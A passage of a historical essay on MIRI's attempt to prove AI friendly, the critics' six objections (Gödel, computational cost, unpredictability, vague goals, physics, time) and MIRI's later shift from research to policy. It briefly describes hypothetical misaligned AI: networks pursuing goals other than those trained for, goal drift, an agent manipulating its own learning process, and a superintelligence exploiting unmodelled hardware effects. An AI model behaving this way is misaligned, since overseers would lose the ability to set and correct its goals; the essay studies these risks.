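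None of the tiling results shows how to choose the first goal, and keeping a good goal does not guarantee that anything good happens. Each AI in an endless line could approve a successor with the right goal and leave the useful work to it. The results also assume an agent with an explicit goal and a known rule for choosing actions, in a world simple enough to describe mathematically. An engineer applying them to a neural network would first have to find out whether the network contains such a goal and rule.

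## The critics' case that proof was infeasible

Some of the institute's sharpest critics knew it well. Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research while the institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and he was still an adviser when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* in October 2010. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel wrote the post after readers of an earlier one told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, also published it.

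The post argued that proof was both unnecessary and infeasible. Goertzel thought it unnecessary because he expected AGI to develop gradually at first and human values to be fairly robust. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser agreed that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it. Feasibility is a separate question, since proof could be both essential and out of reach.

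Between 2003 and 2013, Goertzel and other critics gave six main reasons for thinking proof infeasible. Some apply only to the outcome theorem, which the institute had not promised, and others apply to everything it hoped to prove.

### 1. Logical impossibility

Some critics thought mathematics ruled the project out. In 2006 the computer scientist Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, sketched an argument that nobody could prove an AGI friendly. He seems to have reasoned that proving a system both powerful and safe would include proving it powerful, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem would make impossible. This reconstruction comes from later accounts rather than Legg's own text, and those accounts agree that his argument failed.

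Legg also published a theorem that does hold, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He studied programs that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Legg asked whether a simple predictor could learn every sequence up to some high complexity n.

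A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n. For any predictor, one can write a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor that fails on it.

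A predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n, and this limits what can be proved. Suppose a program searches through every proof in some system of axioms until it finds one showing that a particular predictor learns all these sequences, and then prints that predictor. Suppose also that n is a million and that the search program is 1,000 bits long, plus a few dozen bits to specify n. If the search succeeded, this short program would be a description of the predictor, which would then have a complexity of little more than 1,000. But its complexity has to be about a million, so the search never succeeds, provided that the axioms prove only true statements. Predictors this powerful exist, but nobody can prove that any particular program is one. Legg estimated that the limit applies from an n of about 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a text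 message.

Legg concluded that the development of very general learning algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. He extended this conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarding.

The theorem is about proofs that a program is powerful, so it has limited bearing on safety proofs, which can leave that question open. Suppose an unknown program controls the thermostat from the earlier example, but a few lines of code replace any setting above 25 degrees with 25. It is then easy to prove that the setting never exceeds 25, however capable the unknown program is.

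The problematic sequences are also extremely hard to compute. Legg proved that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute for all large enough n. For the first 300 digits, that limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AGI would probably never need to predict a sequence harder to compute than this. But the simple predictor is far too slow to use, and Legg expected a theory of predictors with realistic time limits to be much more difficult.

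Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also appealed to Gödel. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he pointed out that any proof about an AI's goal must be made in some formal system, and every consistent system of this kind leaves some truths unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued from Gödel's theorem that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than humans. Hibbard thought an AI suited to formal proof would probably have this limitation.

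Neither point seems strong. Some truths are unprovable, but that does not show that a given fact about a carefully designed program is one of them. A proof about a machine also does not restrict the machine to reasoning in the formal system used for the proof. Sawada's verified processor, for example, can run software that guesses or even contradicts itself. Gödel's work does cause difficulties for an AI that has to endorse its own reasoning, as the Löbian obstacle shows, but that is a narrower problem.

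A more common version of the objection relies on undecidability. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Similarly, no checker can correctly label every program "safe" or "unsafe". If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does something harmful if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

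Theorems about all programs do not rule out proofs about a program designed to be provable. These theorems rely on a program written to defeat the checker, and an engineer who wants a proof would write a different one. For example, a program whose only loops count down from a fixed number always stops, even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program does.

Another reply on SL4, a mailing list where much of the debate took place, was *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* (Powell, 2009). It cited a theorem that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so if it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. This is correct but of little practical help, because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

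Engineers have verified modest programs that they had written for the purpose, such as the FM9801 and Davis's theorem prover, so the broad version of this objection, that logic prevents such proofs, is wrong. Legg's more careful conclusion suggests that the most powerful learning systems will be complicated and that people will find them by experiment. Neural networks fit this well, although they would also fit if the theory were merely difficult.

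### 2. Computational cost

An engineer who sticks to provable designs may have to give up speed or ability. In the Scary Idea post, Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would stay close to its initial goal, even given reasonable assumptions about physics and its environment. He thought the only exceptions were imaginary designs needing far too much computing power to build.

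His example was his own design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture). It develops an idea from *Chinese Parent Theorem*, that of a fixed goal evaluator that monitors a changing system. One component searches for better programs to run the system, another predicts what would happen under each, and the goal evaluator scores the possible futures. A tester and a "metaprogram" then control which new program the system adopts. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel's later overview of his work, lists the evaluator, the tester, the metaprogram and the structure of the system's historical records as parts that could stay fixed. The rest can change, and its first version could come from an existing AGI design such as OpenCog.

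Suppose the system considers a million candidate programs, tries each in a thousand possible futures, and needs a day of computing for each trial. One round of improvement would take 2.7 million years on a single computer. The system could shorten this by finding a better predictor or search method, but its fixed parts would keep whatever inefficiencies they began with. If it could rewrite those parts too, an argument that its goal survives would have to cover the rewrites.

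GOLEM is a weak example of a provable but slow design, because nobody has proved it safe. Goertzel (2014) offers only "an informal but careful argument" that the system may be able to keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. In the 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he said it was unclear whether anyone would ever be able to build GOLEM. He still considered it greater progress towards Friendly AI than anything the institute had published, which may have been fair. But one slow, unproved design is little evidence that every provable design must be slow.

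The general claim is false for ordinary hardware. Sawada proved that the FM9801 is equivalent to the simple machine in its specification, even though it works faster. The same method would be difficult to apply to AI, where it would mean describing a slow system that is clearly safe and proving that a fast one is equivalent to it. A fast processor gives exactly the same results as a slow one, but a practical AGI would probably only approximate an ideal design, and the approximation could go wrong in just the cases that matter.

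The institute's supporters had already admitted that the computing power required was a problem. Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, thought it probably possible to verify an AGI's goals if the design could use unlimited computing power. The "critical question" was whether a practical design could also meet the requirements, and Wilson wrote that neither Yudkowsky nor the institute had done much work on this. He had at first thought the requirements might make a practical design impossible, because they excluded or hampered all the powerful methods he knew, including genetic algorithms and some types of neural network. He later came to believe that good replacements existed, but he presented this as a personal opinion and was still working on a demonstration.

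Goertzel and Wilson broadly agreed about what was possible with unlimited computing power. They disagreed about what future engineering would make feasible, and neither had much evidence.

If Goertzel's forecast was right, provable designs would remain far slower than their rivals even after a lot of work, and people who wanted usable systems would replace the proofs with less demanding methods. This has happened with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose practical successors rely on tests or statistics. But this is weak evidence for the forecast, because few people have tried hard to make the proof-based version efficient.

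Goertzel himself kept working on the problem. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he looks for an approach that is both formally sound and practical. He considers systems that could upgrade their hardware and software in ways that earlier versions would not have foreseen, while still trying to preserve certain critical properties. He no longer seems to regard soundness and practicality as incompatible, though he may never have fully held that view.

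### 3. Inherent unpredictability

Goertzel's 2010 post gave a deeper reason for the trade-off. He strongly suspected that a highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would need "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He said that neuroscience, his practical design work and his theoretical work on GOLEM all suggested this, but he did not explain how.

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, had made a fuller argument on SL4 in August 2006. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) began with systems made of many simple parts that interact and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically or get stuck, but a few, which he called Complex with a capital C, develop regular patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts.

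Loosemore's simplest example was Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid where each cell is alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce gliders, groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid, and glider guns, which emit an endless stream of gliders. Loosemore argued that no formula could generate all the regular patterns from the rules.

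Loosemore expected the same of AGI. A designer might build a system from parts that each follow the laws of probability and assume that the whole system would too. Loosemore saw no basis for this assumption once the system had to learn its own concepts from the world. It might run well for a while on knowledge that its programmers had carefully arranged, then gradually stop working. He challenged supporters of such designs to show him a complete working system, because he believed that the complexity would come from the parts that learn and adapt. He concluded that if working AGIs are Complex, "guarantees are impossible", although there might still be other signs of friendliness.

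Loosemore thought the evidence that an AGI must be Complex was overwhelming, but he did not claim to have proved it and added that it might turn out not to be so. In a later comment, he cited papers from 2007 and 2011 as the published versions of the argument.

The argument does not rule out proofs about particular patterns in the Game of Life, even if nobody can derive every pattern from the rules. The first known glider gun, for example, produces a glider every 30 steps. To prove that it will do so forever, it is enough to run it for 30 steps and check that the gun has returned to its original state, with one more glider moving safely away. The proof assumes that the rest of the grid is empty, because a single stray glider could wreck the gun.

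Wilson had replied to this kind of argument in his 2005 message, saying that the institute didn't need to predict what an AI would think or do, only to know that its goals would stay within certain bounds. Within those bounds, he was happy for the system to be Complex to any degree. Ordinary programs can also be unpredictable and still have provable properties. One popular method of sorting a list repeatedly picks an item at random and divides the others into those that come before it and those that come after. Nobody can predict the steps, but it is easy to prove that the list ends up in order.

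This reply works if an AI's goals are separate enough from the rest of the system for someone to prove things about them. Wilson wanted to ensure this by building the AI entirely from rational components, joined so that any combination of them would also be rational. Loosemore denied that a learning system could work like that. Goertzel took a similar view in 2012, when he suggested to Muehlhauser that perhaps no highly intelligent system would be driven strictly by explicit goals, because pursuing them takes much more computation than other kinds of thinking. In his view, real systems would depend partly on implicit processes and might drift from one goal to another. He called this a strong intuition and admitted he had no rigorous argument for it.

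If the critics were right, the prospects for provability would be poor, but AGI would hardly be less dangerous. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008) had used the term "goal drift" for the accidental change of goals that also worried the institute. Goertzel was less alarmed, partly because he expected an intelligent system to drift away from stupid goals such as turning all matter into images of Mickey Mouse, though he had no rigorous argument for that either.

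Wilson accepted that people could probably build an AGI using emergence, given enough computing power, neuroscience or luck. He thought doing so was a terrible idea because the result would probably be hostile to human interests. Both sides therefore expected an AGI of this kind to come without guarantees, but they disagreed about whether any other kind could be built.

If Loosemore was right, we would expect capable systems to surprise their designers with their goals as well as their methods, and nobody to find a distinct part of the system that contained its goal. We would also expect attempts to build an AGI from neatly rational components to stall. No AGI of Wilson's type has appeared, but this is not a strong test, since Wilson knew of nobody else working on one.

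### 4. No precise goal

Even if someone could prove that a certain type of AGI always achieves its goal, they would still have to write the goal down. Goertzel argued in 2010 that "safety" and "friendliness" might be too vague for this. He agreed with Yudkowsky's frequent point that human values are complex, and thought they were also "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting". People understand them largely through experience, empathy and practical skill rather than explicit statements. Goertzel thought an AGI would probably learn them best by interacting with people, which is hard to formalize or guarantee.

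Hibbard had raised a related problem in May 2003 in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. He complained that the institute's design recommendations relied on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, which left their meanings to the programmers or the AI itself. One of the institute's definitions of friendliness required the AI to understand most people's minds in detail, so the AI could apply it only after becoming superintelligent. His main worry was political. He expected wealthy organizations to build the most powerful AIs and to interpret any undefined terms to suit themselves.

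Yudkowsky answered by specifying a procedure for finding the goal instead of the goal itself. He proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly, and then act on the wishes they would share. He called this collective volition, and later coherent extrapolated volition. In 2005 Hibbard acknowledged that the new theory had removed the undefined terms. But he doubted that it would produce a single answer, because a prediction of what people would come to want is a range of possible futures, and their wishes might differ between them. Goertzel dismissed the proposal as science fiction. He preferred his own alternative, coherent aggregated volition, but admitted that it was not neatly formalized either.

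Hibbard's concession was probably too generous. A mathematical version of the procedure would still need to define a person, a wish, and what counts as being better informed. These might be easier to define than goodness, but they are still hard.

Hibbard's own solution had the same weakness. He wanted an AI to recognize human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's happiness using some formula, and give heavy weight to the long term. The institute objected that such a system might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would surely be able to tell people from drawings. But a machine could understand that difference and still pursue a goal that drawings satisfy. Its goal depends on what its happiness detector responds to, which would be very hard to define precisely.

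In his reply, Wilson, like Goertzel and the institute, separated the problem of choosing a good goal ("Friendliness content") from that of reliably keeping it ("Friendliness structure"). He supported Yudkowsky's work on structure but was quite sceptical of his ideas about content. The distinction is a reasonable defence of the goal-preservation and structure theorems, but it offers little reassurance to people who would live with the resulting AI. Like the thermostat set to 91 degrees, the AI could be stuck with a bad goal if nobody can specify a good one.

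If this objection is right, we would expect people to keep finding cases in which an AI could satisfy a proposed definition of friendliness and still do something terrible. We would also expect proofs to succeed mainly for narrow requirements, such as a temperature limit, and people who wanted an AI to share their values to teach it with examples and feedback. The institute's record up to 2014 fits the first prediction. It replaced its definition of friendliness more than once, and its agenda that year still listed value specification as an unsolved problem.

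### 5. The physical world

Goertzel also pointed out that real computers are physical objects, not mathematical ones. Scientists have repeatedly and radically revised their understanding of physics, so a safety proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant after the next revision. Hibbard had made a similar point in 2005, arguing that unsettled physics would make it hard to predict what humanity would want in the distant future.

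Goertzel added a deliberately outlandish example in which an alien race is watching the Earth and will eat people once they reach an IQ of 333. No formal proof can rule this out, and nobody can meaningfully estimate how likely it is.

These examples show that no proof can guarantee a good future whatever happens. Neither can any other method of making AI safe, including the experiments Goertzel preferred, since no amount of experience with early AGIs would rule out the aliens. And a revision of physics need not invalidate a particular proof. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's laws because relativity and quantum mechanics make practically no difference to bridges. Similarly, a proof about a chip could still hold if the new theory implied that the chip's circuits work as designed.

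The institute's reply was available before Goertzel published the post. In *Chinese Parent Theorem*, he had quoted Yudkowsky disclaiming any proof about physical outcomes. The objection is therefore much stronger against the outcome theorem than against the theorems the institute wanted. Goertzel did recognize in the post that any proof about the real world needs assumptions. He suggested that "provably" might mean that safety follows from assumptions that some responsible group, perhaps most scientists or the institute itself, considers reasonable.

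A more worrying version of the objection does not depend on new physics. People often leave known physics out of their models, and a very capable AI might find effects that its designers had ignored. The oscillator that used its circuit board as a radio exploited such an effect by accident. A superintelligent system could look for these effects on purpose, and might do so in its own hardware, where the institute's theorems were meant to apply.

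If the objection is right in this form, systems with valid proofs will still fail, and investigators will usually find that the model left something out. This happened when attackers broke "provably secure" encryption by measuring power consumption, which the model didn't include. Failures caused by a revision of fundamental physics should be much rarer, and none of the critics gave an example of one.

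### 6. Time

A proof would be of little use if it arrived after somebody else had built an unsafe AGI. Hibbard wrote in 2005 that it was hard to imagine the institute building AGI first, given competition from Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project.

Legg put the objection most directly in 2008, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, the institute planned to find an extremely robust solution to friendliness before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. The institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem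 with fewer methods.

Legg took the prospect of danger seriously. The following year he ended a London talk with a disaster scenario set in the early 2020s, according to Wood (2009) in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*.

In a simple model, ten rival teams each have the same small chance of succeeding in any given month, and a careful team has half that chance. The careful team would finish first only about 5% of the time. If it had the same monthly chance as its rivals, it would still finish first only about 9% of the time, so most of the problem is the number of rivals.

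Yudkowsky replied to Legg that making an AI friendly was a way of doing AGI research that ruled out large classes of unstable designs, not a module to add at the end. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that reaching AGI sooner was pointless without knowing that it would turn out well. Legg answered that if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would prefer one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had not considered safety at all. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because it was likely to be the one that mattered.

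Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala developed the objection further in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (January 2013). They expected teams willing to use imperfect, improvised techniques to have a decisive lead over a team that depended on pure theory. People at the institute had told them the opposite, that a theory of friendliness would involve such fundamental insights into intelligence that it would help the institute build an AGI first.

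Fox and Sotala doubted that a theory of friendly AI would produce a provably friendly system. They compared the theory to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that researchers had implemented only in toy versions. They argued that any real system would have to depart from the ideal by using shortcuts and compromises, so the finished AGI would not itself be provably friendly and would need the same practical safeguards as any other. This argument seems too quick, because engineers can use formal verification to check that an implementation matches a precise design. But that check does not help if the shortcuts are changes to the design that the original proof never covered.

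Using illustrative numbers, Fox and Sotala also said they would prefer a 40% chance of achieving a measure that is 40% safe to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying the figures gives a 16% chance of a safe outcome for the partial measure and 10% for complete safety. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the partial measure is 40% safe. Yudkowsky replied that such measures had almost no chance of working, which would make pursuing the partial measure worth practically nothing.

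The critics accepted that the institute's plan could make sense if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, since only a mathematically designed system might then stay friendly. But they did not think anyone could be certain of this, and they joked that a 99% estimate based on intuition really means 70%. They wanted work on imperfect safeguards to proceed alongside the theory. If AGI developed slowly, early systems might help people solve the remaining problems.

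This is the only one of the six objections that concedes a proof might be possible. It also depends on the assumption that nobody can slow the other teams down. Hibbard had rejected that assumption in 2003 and called for a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce safety rules. Regulation that slowed every team would improve a careful team's chances without any progress in mathematics.

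If the critics were right that a theory of friendliness would take too long, groups that did not wait for one would build the most capable AI systems before it was finished. This has happened so far. The leading systems are neural networks, and their makers released them without any proof of friendliness. But the same thing would have happened if such a proof were impossible or required far too many resources, so this outcome does not show which of the critics' other objections were right.

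## What the institute gave up, and the reasons it gave

The institute gave up most of its technical research in three steps. In 2017 it cut back an agenda on machine learning, in 2020 its leaders lost faith in a secret search for new foundations for AI, and in 2024 it parted with the researchers who studied idealised agents. Its published reasons were mostly that the work was going too slowly and that AGI might arrive soon.

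The institute shifted its main effort from mathematics to a programme intended to replace the standard method of training neural networks, and then to campaigning for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Its main effort was never experimenting on neural networks, although most of the field went that way.

### The plan in 2013

In October 2013 Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser what the institute was working on and why. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the conversation and raised their own objections. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

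Yudkowsky thought that nobody else was dealing with the problem, so the institute would have to. It would find people who could map out the theoretical questions, raise money to pay them, and hold research workshops. He had little hope that handing a set of results to some AGI project 30 years later would make it safe. The project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The institute therefore chose its approach knowing that others might well build AGI sooner by a different one. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose designers accept a different architecture and more work to get guarantees about its behavior.

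Amodei asked how low-level the safety work had to be, and whether, for example, a Friendly AI could include a neural network from Google if it could see as well as a person. Yudkowsky was happy to include one if its learning algorithm was well understood and it only supplied beliefs about the world. He was much more nervous about components that choose actions, especially changes to the system's own code. He thought people could fit unproven parts into a design that was friendly overall, but probably could not add friendliness afterwards to a powerful system made of such parts. Steinhardt thought this was more a matter of degree, and that the more safety research people did, the later in a system's development they could add safety.

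They also disagreed about statistics. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees for cases like those already tested. If 1,000 items from a well-mixed barrel are all sound, the next one very probably is too. But a superintelligent system would work in conditions that no earlier test had covered, so it would be like an item from a different barrel. He doubted that testing could justify even 90% confidence in such a system. Muehlhauser's model was a Mars probe, for which engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that Mars probes are a misleading example because space is a simple, nearly empty environment.

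The institute had only recently begun to concentrate on this research. Muehlhauser said it had spent most of its history on strategy, community-building and training in rationality, which other groups had since taken over. He had shifted his own focus to technical work at the start of 2013, partly because no one else seemed likely to do it. MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, but by Muehlhauser's account it concentrated on that work for less than a decade.

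### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

The 2014 agenda was mostly about idealised reasoners. In 2016 the institute added a second agenda, about systems that learn from data. In the comments on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, someone at the institute explained that the new agenda assumed a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which AGI might arrive soon and might use technology no more principled than the deep learning of the day.

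Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Some were about giving a system the right objective, and others were about preventing disaster when the objective is slightly wrong. They imagined asking an AI for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. They would be glad if it rented computers and searched through possible remedies, but not if it filled the world with robotic laboratories that ran experiments quickly and wrecked the biosphere. The eight problems included how to measure a system's side effects so that it could keep them small, and how to make it stop once it had achieved a goal well enough.

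The first problem on the list was ambiguity. Taylor and colleagues retold a parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training pictures, all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American tanks were under cloud, so the network had learned only to measure brightness. A better system would detect that its training pictures included no Soviet tanks under cloud and refer the ambiguity to a person.

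Under the agenda, the institute studied a different kind of system but still wanted very strong guarantees. Taylor and colleagues had in mind results such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They considered conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers and, under certain assumptions, ensures that the set contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 95% of the time. They thought this insufficient because a single error could be disastrous.

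Taylor and colleagues contrasted their agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and others published in the same year. That paper called for "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems", which was much closer to the direction the wider field took. Taylor and colleagues valued it, but preferred broader questions that fewer people had explored.

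MIRI put five researchers on the new agenda: Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey (MIRI 2016). At least six others, including Garrabrant and Demski, stayed with the older one. Soares and Yudkowsky divided their time between research and writing.

The institute rated its own progress every year on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). These are the scores in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017):

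| Research area | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 |
| Vingean reflection, including tiling | 3 | 4 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 |

Most of the machine-learning agenda came under the last two headings, where the institute had hoped for a 3 in 2016. It reduced its work on the agenda during 2017. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) called the problems highly important but "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and said the people working on them had moved on to other projects on good terms. The institute gave the scores when the agenda was only months old, so they are weak evidence that the problems were intractable.

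An outside reviewer also doubted that the institute had changed direction much. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) called the 2016 announcement a mistake but found that most of the institute's published work still belonged to the older agenda.

### A replacement for gradient descent

In 2017 the institute started more ambitious research. Its senior staff had come to think AGI might be closer than they had believed. More money and talent were going into AI, several leading groups had made AGI their stated goal, and the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance. MIRI explained that its staff still assigned a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by 2035, but wanted research that could produce useful results sooner.

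The institute kept the new work private, initially until at least late 2017. It worried that the results might help others build AGI faster, and it didn't want its researchers to have to weigh that risk every time they found something. Keeping results private later became its general policy. MIRI (2017) told donors that it would also continue Agent Foundations, its name for the 2014 line of research.

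Nate Soares gave the first substantial description in November 2018. The main aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. An engineer chooses a numerical score for how well the network does its task. A computer works out how a tiny change in each of the network's numbers would affect the score, moves them all slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats this many times. The network gets better at the task, but nobody has designed its internal workings or necessarily understands them.

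Soares worried that such a network, trained by gradient descent to pursue one goal, might end up pursuing another. He compared this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. It produced people who want things that used to go along with having children, and who now eat ice cream and use birth control. He expected an AGI built on the principles of existing systems to be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

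The institute therefore looked for what Soares called "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". These would have to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, though not necessarily as fast or easy to use, and designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the result. He warned that the new methods would not be classifying images any time soon.

This programme did involve experiments, which is probably one reason people think the institute moved to neural networks. MIRI hired engineers and described the new research as relying much more on programming and experimentation. But the engineers were building software to test the researchers' own ideas. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and often reasoned about it using type theory, a formal way of classifying what programs can take in and return.

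Soares described the purpose of both the old and the new research as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of a child who learns that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and who may then subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer to this, but later ones worked out concepts that any student can now learn. Soares hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming", in time to pass them on to whoever built AGI.

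This also explains why the institute's main new project avoided the central method of machine learning, even though the institute had just decided that AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning. Clearer concepts might have helped the builders of neural networks too, even if the new foundations never worked. But Soares acknowledged that the case for the research was still mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

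He was still optimistic. No one involved expected the research to fail soon, and some hoped it would give them a way to work on every basic problem in alignment. They also had the money to expand. MIRI reported raising $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, with about 42% coming from gifts of cryptocurrency. Its annual spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020.

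### "Largely failed"

A year later the institute reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. Then in December, MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares, who wrote that part of the statement, said he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep putting their main efforts into it. They thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult alignment seemed. He compared the field to a team with a deadline, which may do better to drop a slow project and start one that has a real chance.

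Soares was unsure why the project had failed. He named three possible causes: the institute might have carried it out badly, the subject might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. If the work was done badly, another team could succeed with the same idea. If the subject is very hard, the idea might still work, given many more years. If the theory was wrong, neither a better team nor more time would help. Many at the institute, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

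Outsiders cannot judge between these explanations, because the institute never published the technical details. Secrecy may have been part of the trouble. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets and seemed to go significantly slower as a result, though some at the institute disagreed. Demski also found it hard to see how secret results would ever do any good. The idea was always that if the researchers discovered something good enough, "something would happen", but it was unclear what. This is one researcher's impression, and Demski did not say that secrecy explained the 2020 failure.

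Some people on the project left the institute, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and the institute expected its next projects to differ from the research popular elsewhere.

### Smaller projects on neural networks

The institute did do some work on mainstream machine learning, much of it by Evan Hubinger, who joined discussions about how to align systems trained by gradient descent. Hubinger's largest project of 2020 was an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with more or less existing methods. For each proposal, Hubinger assessed whether the training objective was the right one, whether the trained system would really pursue it, whether people could afford to train the system this way, and whether it would perform as well as less safe alternatives. Hubinger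 also proposed two new versions of debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. This work was theoretical, though, and the 2020 update listed it among the institute's side projects.

Armstrong, by then a research associate, worked with three DeepMind researchers on agents that learn their goals as they go. One of the three, Legg, had argued years earlier that the institute's plan would take too long. The group's paper showed how such an agent could manipulate its own learning process, and under what conditions it could not.

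In November 2021 the institute announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered more than $1 million for a new kind of data set for training models whose inner workings would be easier to see. Leaders thought this was a long shot, but relatively promising. They also hoped the money would attract someone who could run the project without much supervision. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that it was closing the project because neither hope had come true. The field had moved on, and a data set that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later.

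### Policy comes first

The institute spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It had enough money not to need a fundraiser, and its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. The search produced no new main research programme, and in 2023 the institute began to turn to public outreach and governance.

That March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems stronger than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that six months was not enough and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing. In December Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk. In *Malo Bourgon Statement*, he told the senators that alignment was probably solvable in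 principle but might take several generations, and that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before it was solved was human extinction.

In January 2024 the institute announced that it would now put policy first, communications in support of policy second, and research third. Harlan Stewart, who edited its newsletter, explained that the institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

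GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had contributed to the pessimism. They were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms. When the institute polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The hope came from the public and policymakers, who had been more receptive to the institute's warnings than it expected. It still considered policy very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because everything else seemed even less likely to work.

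One staff member added a dissenting note to the announcement, arguing that research was what the institute did best in the longer run and that technical work on safety standards might do more good than appeals to the public.

In its year-end update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. The institute considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

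### The end of the Agent Foundations team

Agent Foundations research continued alongside the secret programme and outlasted it, although the 2020 announcement is sometimes mistaken for the end of that research. By the institute's own scores, the research was going well. The institute had predicted only limited progress in 2017 on the group of problems that includes tiling, and afterwards gave itself 4 out of 5.

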